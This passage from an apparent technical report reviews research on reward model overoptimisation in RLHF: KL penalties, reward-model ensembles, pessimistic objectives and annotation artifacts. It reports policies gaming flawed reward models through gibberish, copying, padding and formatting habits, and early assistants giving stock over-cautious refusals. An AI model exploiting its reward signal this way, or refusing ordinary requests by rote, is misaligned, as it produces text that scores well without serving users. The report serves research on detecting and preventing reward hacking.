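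D does not appear in any comparison, but its only feature is the second one, and the comparisons between A and B provide plenty of evidence about that feature. Coverage in this proof therefore means that labelled pairs vary in the features of the best answers, even if those exact answers are missing. The data need not cover the features of bad answers, so in principle the method can avoid loops that nobody labelled. But if the data cover the best answers poorly, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to more general reward functions and shows that some coverage condition of this kind is necessary.

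A practical ensemble only roughly approximates this method, because it has a few fitted models instead of every plausible one. In the four-answer example, five models trained on all the data from different seeds would all learn from B's lucky win. Bootstrap resampling would do better. Each resample has about a 37% chance of omitting that comparison, so the chance that at least one of five models would be trained without it is 90%. Resampling would hardly help against an artifact in 500 pairs, since each model would still be trained on about 316 of them. Coste and colleagues avoided giving their models less data because doing so makes each one less accurate.

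Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks. They suggest approximations, and see their analysis as a reason to keep the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model to be pessimistic, and reports that policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

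Artifacts violate a different assumption, that the labels reflect the true reward. Suppose a word has no effect on quality, but biased selection has discarded half the examples that count against it. As calculated earlier, the fitted weight is 0.69 instead of zero. A pessimistic estimate two standard errors lower would be about −0.65 with 10 pairs, 0.27 with 100 and 0.65 with 10,000. Pessimism protects the policy when there are few labels, but collecting more in the same biased way removes that protection.

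## Experiments on optimisation strength and the KL penalty

Most of the direct evidence about the KL penalty comes from experiments published between 2019 and 2022, on older models. In these experiments, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. A penalty kept the policy closer to the reference model and its text more fluent, but it did not make the reward model's scores more accurate.

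### Fluency with and without a penalty

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a cheerful style. In one test, the reward came from a classifier they had trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy wrote gibberish. The paper prints six continuations of three passages, and all six are the same string, which includes "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave the policy's text an average score equivalent to a 99.97% chance of being positive.

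They also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied but does not depend on the reference model. The output varied a little more but was still gibberish. Since a KL penalty also encourages variety, this test suggests that the penalty improves fluency mainly by pulling the output towards natural text. The string seems to result from a coverage gap, since product reviews would seldom contain anything like it, but nobody traced "easily" back to the reviews.

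In the experiments with human labellers, the KL penalty helped define the task. Labellers judged only how positive or how descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

A bug in one run separated the effects of the reward and the KL penalty. It flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers would like least. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy kept "regularizing towards natural language". They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

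Their description is puzzling at first, because reversing both terms of the usual reward would pay the policy to drift. It makes sense if the first flip reversed the whole reward, penalty included, and the second flip turned the penalty back the right way. The policy would then have maximised

$$-r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}$$

This was one accidental run with nothing to compare it to. Its result fits the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the reference model determines which text is plausible and the reward determines which plausible text becomes common. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not stop the model from optimising a completely wrong reward.

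The same paper reports a milder case with real labels. After training on 60,000 human choices between summaries, the policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had not intended the model to copy, and they suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The preference was partly justified, since 26 of 30 post summaries and 29 of 30 article summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset before training. The KL penalty did not prevent the copying, probably because the starting model already copied some of the time.

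### How penalty strength affects drift

Setting β does not fix how far a policy will go. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so in some experiments they chose a target divergence and let β adjust:

$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{KL_t - KL_{target}}{KL_{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

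The clip function keeps the error e<sub>t</sub> between −0.2 and 0.2. With a target of 10 nats, a policy at 11 nats has an error of 0.1, and β rises by 1%. At 12 nats or more, β rises by the maximum of 2% per update, and doubling it at that rate takes 35 updates. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. Using a target makes runs easier to compare, but it weakens the penalty whenever the policy is below the target, whether or not further drift would improve the text.

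Stiennon and colleagues used fixed penalties. Three of their summarisation policies had the same starting model and the same reward model:

| β | Final KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 nats |
| 0.07 | 9.4 nats |
| 0.05 | 19.0 nats |

Halving β multiplied the divergence by five. This is fairly close to the fourfold rise that simple theory predicts, since divergence would vary with 1/β² if rewards were normally distributed and training reached the best policy. A small change in β therefore causes a large change in divergence. The same β also does not give exactly the same divergence across projects, or even across models in one project. At β = 0.05, the two final policies ended at 18.0 and 14.0 nats.

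Training may also stop well short of the best reward possible at a given KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues estimated this optimum for the review-classifier task and found that their policies were significantly below it after two million training samples. Longer training mostly closed the gap, so a penalty that looks safe in a short run may look safe partly because the run was short.

### Where quality peaks

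Stiennon and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they had people judge the text at each level of optimisation. Labellers' ratings rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The most heavily optimised policy summarised a post about a work computer, a saved password and a replacement who watched Netflix all day. Its summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Almost none of what it says appears in the reference summary. The reward model predicted much better ratings for this policy than labellers gave it.

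Quality also fell when the researchers optimised ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary and uses no preference labels. Under best-of-n, quality peaked sooner with ROUGE than with the learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Overoptimisation can therefore happen with any imperfect measure, so a fall in quality does not by itself show that the labels were bad.

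Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model because human ratings are too expensive for mapping such curves in detail. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the result with the gold model.

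Two formulas fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

R is the average gold score, measured from zero at the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constant a describes how much each unit of distance helps at first, and b how fast that benefit shrinks. Each method has its own a and b. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty strength β.) The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

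The peak for reinforcement learning is where the slope is zero:

$$a - b \log d - b = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad d = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,d$$

With invented values of a = 0.5 and b = 0.16, the gold score peaks at 1.34 when d = 8.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 70 nats.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 1.34 |
| 200 | 1.08 |
| 518 | 0 |

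In this example, the first 10 nats give three quarters of the possible gain, so a developer who stops well before the peak loses little. The position of the peak is very sensitive to b. Reducing b to 0.14 would move the peak from 70 to 171 nats and raise the best score to 1.83. In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller b while a stayed about the same, so a larger reward model helped mainly by withstanding more optimisation. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimise faster, although it had less to gain.

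Simple noise cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. An answer with a proxy score of 4 then has an expected gold score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 8 has an expected gold score of 4. Half of each gain in proxy score is error, but the expected gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what this report calls a coverage gap, where text is unlike the proxy's training data and the relationship between the two scores no longer holds.

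In this design, the gold model defines quality, so its labels are correct by definition and the proxy can't learn human annotators' mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not capture the difference between the labels and what people want. If the gold model had itself learned to overvalue a word, its score would keep rising as that word became more common in the output.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimised policies against one, the "train" model, and used the other, the "test" model, only to score the results. This check can miss errors that both models share. The two scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the test score lower. Larger reward models, up to 52 billion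 parameters, were more robust.

The gap between the scores reflects errors that depend on which half of the data each reward model was trained on. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive because the two reward models may fail in the same way, as they would if both halves contained the same annotation artifact. A widening gap is good evidence of overoptimisation, but overoptimisation can also occur when the gap is narrow.

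### Whether a penalty beats stopping early

A KL penalty could help by making the policy stop sooner or by leading it to better text at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested for the second effect by training policies with penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as ending the run sooner would have.

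The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so none of the extra reward reflected an improvement in quality. The penalty made the policy more efficient at earning proxy reward per nat, as the objective is designed to do, but that reward included the proxy's errors as well as its correct judgements. The researchers then set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

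This result comes from one set of runs, and Gao and colleagues warn that it could be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their runs without a KL penalty were still constrained, because PPO limits how much the policy changes in each update. This limit slows the drift from the reference model, and they do not know why it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

The finding is compatible with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, because they ran that training to the end and an earlier version of the policy might have been both cheerful and readable. A penalty gives the policy a point at which to settle, so the developer does not have to stop training at the right moment. Stopping early requires a quality measure other than the reward model, or at least a divergence limit chosen in advance.

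Bai and colleagues used very little KL penalty, without much apparent harm. Their β was only 0.001 and the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 points. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.1-point advantage raises the probability that a response is preferred from 50% to 52.5%. They remark that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies still improved according to human raters, but less than the reward model predicted, partly because the training prompts differed from real conversations.

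These results fit the formula for the best policy, which raises an answer's probability by the same factor whether its high score is accurate or inflated. The reference model's probabilities can also be a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare pairs of summaries, and checked how often they chose the one to which a supervised model, trained only to imitate human summaries, assigned the higher probability. Labellers chose it in 54% of pairs written by a supervised model of the same size, but in only 47% of pairs written by the policy after reinforcement learning, which is no better than chance. On those latter pairs, the reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. However, these summaries were all reasonably fluent. Probability under the reference model should be much better at separating a fluent summary from a string of garbled words, so the penalty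 is suited to that use.

### Quality curves do not count repetition

The gold score can fall without the text becoming repetitive. Gao and colleagues give best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which was wrong but grammatical. It had a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. At 30,000 samples, the highest-scoring answer was a pothole and the gold score recovered to 0.55, so results for a single prompt can differ considerably from the average.

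The short outputs in these experiments also limited how much repetition could appear. Bai and colleagues capped answers at 32 tokens in the split-data experiments, which left little room for a loop. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The garbled phrases described earlier recur from one summary to the next.

Ziegler and colleagues counted repeated phrases within their summaries and found very few, both after supervised training and after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning policies had a KL penalty, but there was no matching count for policies without one, so the result doesn't show that the penalty prevented repetition. In Pang and colleagues' translation experiments, repetition persisted even with stronger penalties.

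Many of the early policies that Bai and colleagues trained gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to their harmlessness labels, which they had collected by asking crowd workers to pick the more harmful of two answers. These labels taught the reward model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so a stock refusal could score very well. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem. The researchers did not relabel the data and retrain, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

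### The penalty in current practice

The KL penalty remains the textbook safeguard against overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues include it in their 2026 statement of the standard RLHF objective, and Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls it the main means of limiting overoptimisation in practice. Neither says how strong a penalty the leading developers use.

DPO has the same kind of limit on drift but can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results for DPO and related methods with about half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length did not remove the overoptimisation and may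 have made it worse.

They also found that policies with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, as smaller models did. A tight KL limit may therefore favour the simplest patterns in the labels, because a policy can exploit them without moving far from the initial model. If that holds generally, a developer who strengthens the penalty could see less gibberish and relatively more padding or stock formatting.

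Some developers drop the KL penalty when training on problems with checkable answers. A program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution is as reliable for unfamiliar wording as for familiar wording, so the usual reason for staying close to the reference model largely disappears. A policy may also need to move far from the reference model to learn new methods of reasoning, and without a penalty the developer need not run the reference model during training. Shah and colleagues, however, used a penalty when training on checkable mathematics problems.

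Even a reliable checker leaves most of the text unscored. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward for the final answer does not assess the steps before it, which can encourage guessing and made-up reasoning. A derivation that repeats itself for a page gets the full reward if it ends with the right number. Without a penalty, such a reward does little to discourage repetition unless the repetition leaves no room for the answer.

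The newest test concerns how far a policy should go for a given amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the improvement Δ in average true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain grows at first with the square root of K, as in the earlier experiments. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise the limit on the gain, because the labels do not contain enough information to direct it.

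Extra data helps surprisingly little because the budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. In the most favourable case, with p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a budget of about 7.6 nats and 300,000 allow 13.3. Three hundred times as many labels therefore raise the limit on improvement by only 32%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than the alternatives they tried, with or without label noise. They optimised with best-of-n and by reweighting the reference model's answers, not with reinforcement learning, so their budgets should not be applied directly to PPO, which uses many more nats of KL divergence for the same improvement.

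The theory also treats every labelling error as random. If the labels share an artifact, a developer who followed the formula would allow more drift with a larger dataset, giving the policy more room to exploit the artifact.

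## Experiments with ensembles

In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that policies trained against ensembles still wrote overlong summaries and too many lists. The results probably differ mainly because the labels contained different kinds of error. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which favours no particular word or habit, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements, which can contain systematic patterns.

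### Ensembles trained on randomly flipped labels

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. They then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators, and kept an unflipped copy for comparison. They trained five proxy reward models on each version, usually with 44 million parameters per model. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

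In best-of-n with flipped labels, the gold score eventually fell when the researchers chose answers by the mean of the five proxy scores. It did not fall under the minimum or the variance penalty, even at 12,500 samples. All three rules ended with a higher gold score than the average single proxy, by up to about 30% without flipped labels and 75% with them. (The abstract gives 70%.)

These percentages may exaggerate how much more an ensemble helps when labels are noisy, because they depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero. Win rates do not depend on the zero point, and they were almost the same with and without flipped labels. The gold model scored the answer chosen with the variance penalty higher than the one chosen by a single proxy on 57.2% of prompts when no labels were flipped and 58.2% when some were.

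Win rates also help separate the effect of averaging from that of pessimism. The table shows how often each kind of ensemble beat single proxies when 25% of the labels were flipped.

| Proxy size | Optimisation | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

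In best-of-n, averaging alone gave most of the benefit. In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty added another seven or eight points to the win rate, although these win rates varied by three or four points across single proxies.

In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic objectives, the minimum and the variance penalty, reduced the fall in gold score but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 eliminated the fall without noticeably reducing quality, and the fall did not return when the researchers extended a run from 3,000 steps to 10,000. With a single proxy, preventing the fall required a penalty of 0.2, and the policy ended with a much lower gold score.

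The variance between the five proxies' scores during training suggests why the variance penalty worked. With flipped labels, a policy trained on the mean score moved towards text on which the proxies disagreed, and the variance grew about 2.5-fold. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

Coste and colleagues also print sample answers to two prompts, which give a little evidence of how ensembles affect repetition. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained against a single proxy named the right one and then called it "a popular destination for travelers from around the world" four times. The policies trained against ensembles did not loop on this prompt, although one placed the airport 70 miles east of the city. On the second prompt, which asked for an analogy to explain cloud computing, the policy trained with the variance penalty also repeated itself, using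 the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times.

The researchers conclude that the pessimistic methods gave strong answers where single proxies did poorly. They suspect that the single proxy had learned to reward length regardless of content. The samples fit that explanation, but two prompts are too few to establish how often either kind of policy produces repetitive text. The cloud-computing answer also shows that an ensemble does not always prevent repetition.

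### Ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles in two ways. In a fine-tuning ensemble, five reward models start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in the seed used when they learn from preferences. In a pretraining ensemble, each reward model starts from its own separately pretrained language model, one of the five described earlier. They used human comparisons of Reddit summaries and of chatbot answers. For a third task, they rewarded summaries of news articles for agreeing with the facts in the article.

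The next table shows how often the best of 64 Reddit summaries, chosen by the mean score, beat a summary from the starting policy.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At the largest size, using a pretraining ensemble instead of a single model reduced the share of summaries that failed to win from 14.7% to 10.0%. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons, so it could have learned the same artifacts as the models it was judging. If it did, these win rates would not reveal them.

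The limits of the ensembles were clearer with reinforcement learning. The same judge gave the following scores to policies trained against the smallest reward models.

| KL penalty β | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

At the weakest penalty, quality dropped sharply in all three cases, though least for the pretraining ensemble. With larger reward models, this judge's scores showed no such drop for pretraining ensembles. The researchers then used a second judge, a general-purpose language model that had not been trained on these comparisons, to assess policies trained against the largest reward models. Its scores showed more cases in which quality fell as the policy drifted, so the first judge's scores had probably been too high.

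The researchers also measured how the text itself changed as they trained policies against a pretraining ensemble of 770-million-parameter models:

- **Lists.** About half of the chatbot's answers came to contain a list. In the preference data, lists appeared in only about 8% of answers, whether preferred or rejected.
- **Length and copying.** Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. In the labelled data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
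- **Missing detail.** Summaries rewarded for factual agreement became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

None of this text was degenerate, and the lists are at worst formulaic. The increases in length and copying look most like effects of an annotation artifact, since the labels slightly favoured both and training greatly amplified them. The lists are harder to explain this way because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so counting them in the labelled data would not have revealed a problem.

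Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the ensembles failed because all the members rewarded these habits. The evidence for this is strong for length, which grew substantially under every member and under the ensemble. It is weaker for lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that used them in about half of their answers. The published results for these habits also come from ensembles that used the mean, so taking the minimum or adding a variance penalty might still have limited the use of lists.

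### Why the two studies disagree

Random flips weaken patterns in the labels, while systematic errors create them. Suppose that answers containing a certain word win a share p of their comparisons. After a random 25% of the labels are flipped, the share becomes

$$p' = 0.75\,p + 0.25\,(1 - p) = 0.25 + 0.5\,p$$

A word that has no effect on quality wins half of its comparisons both before and after the flips. A word that won 95% before the flips wins 72.5% after them, which lowers its fitted bonus from 2.94 to 0.97.

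Now suppose that annotators make the same number of mistakes, but always in the word's favour. A harmless word should lose half of its comparisons. If annotators wrongly choose it in half of those, 25% of the labels are again wrong, but the word now wins 75% of the time. Every reward model trained on these labels tends to give the word a bonus of ln 3, or 1.10, whatever the model's seed.

Flipping labels at random is therefore not a test of annotation artifacts. It could still create a few artifacts if several flips happened to favour the same rare word, but Coste and colleagues did not look for such words.

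The flips created noise that each proxy fitted differently. From the start of reinforcement learning, the five scores differed much more when the labels had been flipped. The researchers also found it difficult to observe overoptimisation in best-of-n without the flips, so in that setting the ensembles were largely correcting a problem caused by random errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the remaining failures that Eisenstein and colleagues saw to errors that the ensemble members shared.

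The studies also differed in what they measured. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on scores from a gold model, which cannot reveal the gold model's own biases. Eisenstein and colleagues measured length, copying and formatting directly. The same measurements might have shown similar changes in the policies that Coste and colleagues trained.

Differences in the ensembles do not explain the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reported the more optimistic result, even though they varied only the fine-tuning seed, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the less effective method.

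The two studies also found benefits of roughly similar size, and they differ mainly on whether any serious problem remained. If the Bradley-Terry formula held for the win rates on Reddit summaries, the largest fine-tuning ensemble would beat a single model about 54% of the time, and the pretraining ensemble about 61%. The corresponding figure for the 44-million-parameter proxies was about 58%. This comparison is rough because the tasks and judges differ, but it suggests that both studies found a moderate improvement.

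### How well disagreement predicts error

An earlier experiment cast doubt on the idea that disagreement between ensemble members identifies the answers a reward model scores inaccurately. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained ensembles to judge summaries. Each member started with different values in its final layer and trained on a different random half of the data.

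To measure the ensemble's errors, they needed labels whose true probabilities they knew. They trained one reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the true probabilities, and used them to label a smaller dataset for the ensemble. They then compared the ensemble's disagreement about each pair of summaries with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42.

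A correlation of 0.36 is weak. If disagreement and error followed a joint normal distribution, then of two pairs chosen at random, the one with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When people labelled the comparisons on which the members disagreed most, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than when the comparisons were chosen at random.

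Gleave and Irving did not train a policy against their ensembles, so their result concerns ordinary summaries. Disagreement between reward models may be a better warning sign when a policy has learned to exploit them. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about a policy's answers as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak. A weak correlation across ordinary text is therefore consistent with the variance penalty's success in the experiments with flipped labels.

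Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, starting from a pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but staying close to it limits how much the members' predictions differ.

The later experiments with pretraining seeds support this suspicion. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose by 2.21 points. The rise was 1.96 points when measured by other reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. About 11% of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the fine-tuning seed, and another 13% to the pretraining. The remaining 76% includes both real improvement and any errors that all the models shared.

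Even models from different developers can share enough errors for a policy to exploit when their verdicts are averaged. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four language models as the reward. The models came from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, and the Qwen model was the policy itself. Averaging made the reward smoother. Accuracy improved at first, then declined with longer training while the reward kept rising. The evaluators gave yes-or-no judgements and had not learned from preference labels, so the decline does not point to an annotation artifact.

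### Whether pessimism beats the mean

Outside the experiments with flipped labels, pessimistic rules have shown little advantage over the mean. On Reddit summaries, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the mean with the minimum, the median and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation. With the largest pretraining ensemble, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons and the minimum won 88.3%. With the smallest, the minimum was slightly ahead, with 72.7% to the mean's 72.1%. Small reward models probably make more errors that differ between members, and these are the errors a pessimistic rule can correct.

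Afrin and Shihab made a similar comparison using five reward models and mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and the ensemble picked one. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 44 problems. The ensemble picked a right answer for 12 problems when it used the mean, and for 13 when it used either the minimum or the variance penalty. The best single reward model picked a right answer for 9.

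A difference of one problem is almost no evidence about which rule is better. Using an ensemble instead of a single model had a clearer, though still small, benefit. Averaged over every possible choice of members, five reward models picked a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than one did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. The ensemble's scores also overstated the quality of the chosen answers by less. This reduction was easier to detect than the gain in quality, so a less inflated score does not guarantee a much better answer.

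These comparisons used best-of-n with at most 64 answers, which optimises against the reward model much less strongly than reinforcement learning does. In the reinforcement learning runs with the smallest reward models and the weakest KL penalty, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tuning ensemble's score from −1.31 to −1.19 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from −0.82 to −0.96.

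### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of five full reward models needs five times as much memory as a single model and has to score each answer five times. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable improvement from three members to four but little from four to five. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports a similar levelling-off for groups of models that generate their own rewards. Accuracy improved only marginally from two models to four and stayed flat or fell at eight, while memory use kept growing. The models shared a fixed number of training samples, so each model in a larger group also had fewer samples to learn from.

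For Reddit summaries, one larger reward model was a better use of memory than an ensemble of smaller ones. A pretraining ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models, with 3.9 billion parameters in total, won 85.0% of comparisons, while a single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3%. The five smallest models together had 1.1 billion parameters and won 72.1%, while a single 770-million-parameter model won 79.2%.

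Coste and colleagues point out that a larger reward model requires a larger pretrained language model, which may not be available, whereas a fine-tuning ensemble only requires training several copies of an existing one. They also found that ensembles still helped with larger proxy reward models, so a developer with enough computing power could combine the two approaches. A pretraining ensemble lacks the advantage of reusing an existing model because someone has to pretrain each member. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models so that others wouldn't have to pretrain their own.

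Several methods reduce the compute an ensemble needs by letting its members share most of their parameters. The method that needs the least compute gives one network several final layers, each of which outputs its own score. The network processes each answer once, but the members differ only in their final layers.

Adapter ensembles allow more variation. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters (2 × 4,096 × 16), compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five such corrections add about 4% to the memory for that matrix, but the model must still process each answer once for every adapter. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found adapter ensembles more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of final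 layers.

Weight averaging further reduces the compute needed for scoring. The developer trains several reward models from the same pretrained model, averages their parameters and keeps only the averaged model, so each answer needs only one pass. If the original models differ little, the averaged model's score is close to the mean of their scores. But it gives only one score per answer, so the developer cannot take the minimum or penalise variance between scores.

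Eisenstein and colleagues found a larger benefit from varying the pretraining than from varying only the fine-tuning, but they note that the published work on adapters and weight averaging varied only the fine-tuning. Weight averaging would be hard to extend to separately pretrained networks, because these usually arrange their internal features differently, and averaging their parameters would disrupt the features of each.

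Another option is to estimate uncertainty from one reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AdvPO, which constructs a range of plausible rewards around a trained model and optimises the policy against a pessimistic reward from that range. Eisenstein and colleagues object that the range reflects only the uncertainty due to the limited number of preference pairs and omits the uncertainty from pretraining.

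Recent accuracy tests also give developers little reason to use an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared an ensemble with a single reward model, both built on Gemma 2B. On RewardBench, the ensemble scored 65.2% and the single model 64.5% after training on 40,000 examples. After 400,000 examples, the ensemble scored 67.0% and the single model 68.2%. With the newer Gemma 2 2B, the ensemble led by 2.1 points after 40,000 examples and by 0.7 after 400,000. These figures measure accuracy on fixed pairs of answers, so they may not reflect an ensemble's main benefit, which is to prevent a policy from exploiting one model's mistakes.

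It is unclear how often developers use ensembles in products. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call ensembling a "widely used practice", but they support this by citing research experiments, not deployed systems.

### The missing test with a planted artifact

No published experiment appears to plant a systematic artifact in the labels and then train a policy against an ensemble. *RRM* (2024) comes close. It added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to preferred answers in the training data with a probability of 10%, then inserted the same opening into some of a chatbot's answers and used best-of-n to test whether reward models would choose those answers. It compared ordinary training with a modified training method and did not use an ensemble.

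An ensemble that varied only the seed would probably fail this test. The researchers added the opening only to preferred answers, so hardly any rejected answers would contain it, and every member would learn to reward it.

The outcome is harder to predict for a weaker artifact, such as the list formatting that Zhang and colleagues inserted in a small share of their preference pairs. Pessimism would help only if the ensemble members learned reward bonuses of very different sizes for it.

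Repeating the formatting experiment with several seeds would show how much the bonuses vary. Researchers could also train each ensemble member on labels from a different group of annotators. If only some groups favoured the planted habit, the members should disagree about it, and a pessimistic rule could penalise that disagreement.

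## Experiments that repair the labels or the reward model

KL penalties and ensembles limit how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward model, but they leave the flaw in place. Developers can also try to remove it by collecting better labels, changing the training pairs or redesigning the reward model. In experiments, several of these repairs produced better policies with few extra resources. It is harder to show that a repair removed a flaw rather than replacing it with another.

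### New labels and altered examples

The most direct repair is to have people label what the policy now writes. The translation ratings that Pang and colleagues studied included only 58 highly repetitive translations. If a tenth of a policy's new translations were that repetitive, labelling 1,000 new translations would add about 100 repetitive examples. New labels can also help when the reward model overvalues a word because the original examples were a biased selection, since by then the policy is using that word in bad answers too. They don't help if the annotators themselves prefer the word.

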